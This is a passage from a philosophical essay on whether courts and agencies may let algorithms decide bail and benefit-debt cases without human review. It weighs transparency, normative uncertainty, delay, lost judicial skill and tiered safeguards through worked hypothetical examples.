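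Huq also thinks we should ask whether a flawed system classified Taylor, not whether it made a mistake about her. This seems wrong. Courts will convict some innocent people, and we accept this because we can't tell which ones they are. That doesn't justify ignoring somebody who can prove her innocence. If Garrick produces his hospital record, the model's accuracy about most people is no reason to disregard it.

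Better training data wouldn't necessarily have helped Taylor, since even an excellent model will make mistakes if somebody gives it false information about her. Huq's studies of overrides are mostly about people who second-guess predictions or choose sentences, not officials who check records.

### Whether human judges are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, challenge the demand for understanding. They suspect that people expect more transparency from machines than any human could provide. Hill opposes their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarizing it as the claim that because opaque machines are at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.

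The first premise is partly true. Garrick's judge may sincerely believe that she jailed him for missing hearings and not realise that tiredness or dislike of his manner influenced her. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

The second premise is weaker. Nobody can redesign a judge's brain, but a county can choose a readable model over an opaque one. A hidden fault in the model also affects everyone it scores. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

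A judge's reasons are also useful even if we can't observe her thinking. Suppose she rules that being in hospital doesn't excuse Garrick because he could have phoned the court. A higher court can decide that the law doesn't require a phone call. If it upholds her ruling, the next defendant's lawyer can point out that his client did phone. Her reasons commit her to a position that other people can hold her to. A list of percentages from SHAP creates no such commitment, because the model may treat the next man's absence differently.

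Huq objects that reasons built into code may be harder to manipulate after the fact than a judge's reasons. That is a good argument for written rules that people can read. Parliament could also hold an agency responsible for whatever explanation its software prints, but an official would then have to be able to defend that explanation.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, shows why we shouldn't claim too much for human reasons. She writes about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one *ought* to do. To apply this to Amsel's appeal, suppose the outcome depends on whether Amsel should have declared an end-of-season bonus. The judge thinks it 60% likely that she should follow the letter of the statute, which counts the bonus against Amsel, and 40% likely that she should follow its purpose, which doesn't. The judge also thinks that wrongly taking Amsel's money would be three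 times as bad as wrongly letting her keep it. The expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she rules against Amsel and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she rules for her, so she rules for Amsel.

Her written judgment will probably argue from the statute's purpose and leave out the sum. On Cox's account, even an honest, rational judge may give an explanation that doesn't match how she decided. This is a problem for Tasioulas, who wants the stated legal reason to be what produced the ruling. The mismatch matters less if we value reasons because they bind the judge, since a higher court can still examine her argument and others can still rely on it.

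### What "better" means

Cox thinks normative uncertainty weakens the claim that machines decide better just as much. Somebody has to tell the machine what to aim for, and that person may not know. In the bail study, the algorithm could have either reduced crime or put fewer people in jail, and no amount of data can show which to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, and they also considered violent crime and racial inequality. But researchers can only test for aims that somebody has thought of and knows how to measure.

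Cox has two objections to legislators simply picking the aim most likely to be right. Doing so ignores what is at stake if that aim turns out to be wrong, and it can violate dominance, the rule that we shouldn't choose an option that is worse by some standards and better by none. Suppose a county sets its software only to minimise missed hearings, and a text reminder would work as well for Garrick as an ankle tag. The software could assign him the tag, although nobody thinks it is better and many people would think it worse.

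We then have to decide whether to settle such doubts with a rule or case by case. Cox has no general answer. Self-driving cars need rules because there is no time to deliberate just before a crash, whereas courts may exist partly to confront hard cases. A rule mostly suits Amsel's debt but not Garrick's detention. Even if a model correctly gives him a 38% chance of missing a hearing, somebody must decide whether that is enough to jail a man who has a job and hasn't been convicted.

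### The cost of waiting for a person

People take longer than software to decide cases. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against debts like Amsel's, 600 of them are right, and a tribunal needs two years to hear them all. A program that decides 90% of cases correctly could clear 540 of those 600 next week. Some of the 600 would accept a one-in-ten risk of a wrong answer to avoid the wait.

How much harm a delay does depends largely on what happens while the person waits. If the agency can't collect until a person has heard the appeal, Amsel worries for two years but keeps her money. If it collects first, she goes without £2,990 for two years before anyone has considered whether she owes it. Garrick could be in jail while he waits, which is acceptable only if the wait is very short.

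So the principle needs a further rule that people normally keep their rights until a human has decided. The state would then bear most of the burden of delay, and it is also the party that can hire more judges. This rule doesn't work between private parties, because Amsel goes without her overtime pay for as long as the hotel keeps it.

### Who would notice if the machine got worse?

A machine that decides better than people today may not do so next year, because conditions change, as they did in Bernalillo County after the pandemic. Somebody has to notice such changes, which makes Lord Sales's worry about lost skill serious. A judge who has approved 5,000 recommendations without ever deciding bail herself may have little basis for doubting the next one.

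Replacing judges would also make the program harder to test. Kleinberg and colleagues could evaluate their model because some judges were more lenient than others. If one program decided every case by the same cut-off, that variation would disappear, and nobody would learn how the people it jailed would have behaved if released. A court could find out by releasing a few of them at random, although it might struggle to defend this to the public. It could also have judges decide one case in twenty without seeing the program's answer, which would keep them in practice and show where their decisions differed from the program's.

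However, this argument justifies keeping only some human decisions. If judges can preserve their skill by deciding one case in twenty, the people in the other nineteen can't use this argument to demand a judge.

### A perfectly accurate machine

Suppose engineers solve all these problems. One program always knows what Amsel owes, and another always knows whether Garrick will return to court.

Much of the case for the principle would disappear, because there would be no mistakes for a reviewer to catch. Amsel would still have a claim to know why she owed the money. But if the notice explained this correctly and an official took responsibility for the decision, she might gain little from having a person consider her file beforehand. The main exception is Susienka's argument about respect, which applies only if Amsel's loss is grave enough.

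That argument clearly applies to Garrick. A program may correctly predict that he will miss his hearing, but no person has faced what jail will do to him and decided to impose it. Taylor's argument about condemnation also still holds, since he assumed an accurate program from the start, but it applies only to punishment.

The argument that rulings must rest on legal reasons also still holds, and it casts doubt on the idea of a perfectly accurate judge. If, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks, some cases have no right answer until a court decides them, a machine has no right answer to find in those cases. Even if Garrick's judge knew for certain that he would miss his hearing, she could still choose to jail him, send an officer to fetch him that morning, or postpone the hearing.

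### Three compromises

A legislature could let machines decide only in the affected person's favour. A program could release Garrick or cancel Amsel's debt, but a person would have to decide every other case. The principle already allows this, because neither of them would lose a right through the machine's decision.

It would also shorten the queue. Suppose the program correctly judges 90% of the 400 people who owe money and 90% of the 600 who don't. It would cancel 540 debts correctly and 40 by mistake, leaving the tribunal with 420 appeals instead of 1,000. Hearing them would take about ten months rather than two years. If each of the 40 owed as much as the agency claims from Amsel, the state would lose £119,600, which seems a reasonable price.

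Bail is harder because someone the program wrongly releases may hurt another person. The judge would also know she had Garrick's file because the program hadn't released him, which could influence her much as a score of 8 would. The court could reduce this effect by also sending her the files of randomly selected people the program would have released. But the compromise can't settle Amsel's overtime dispute, since any ruling in her favour goes against the hotel.

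Alternatively, a machine could decide every case as long as everyone had the right to appeal to a human. Michigan's fraud cases support Huq's doubts about who appeals. Amsel would have to understand the notice, find her payslips and be willing to argue with the agency, and Garrick would have to appeal from jail.

Appeals would protect people better if they were automatic and no decision took effect until the appeal was over. But then a person would decide every case before anybody lost a right, much as the strong reading requires. A right to appeal afterwards seems enough only for small losses that the state can fully repay.

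The most promising compromise is to require stronger safeguards as the loss gets more serious. A small fixed fine could follow from a readable rule if people had a way to object. A debt of more than two weeks' income could require an official to check the records and the rule before sending the notice. Jail could require everything in the strong reading. Garrick could then be detained only if a judge understood his score and decided for herself that he should be. An official would have to check Amsel's debt, which might take a few minutes with her payslips.

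Tying the threshold to income takes into account that the same debt is more serious for Amsel than for a surgeon. But if the threshold were two weeks' income, about £460 for Amsel, the agency could avoid it by splitting her debt into thirteen demands for £230, one for each fortnight she claimed, and sending them without anybody reading them. To prevent this, the law would have to apply the threshold to the total the agency demanded from her.
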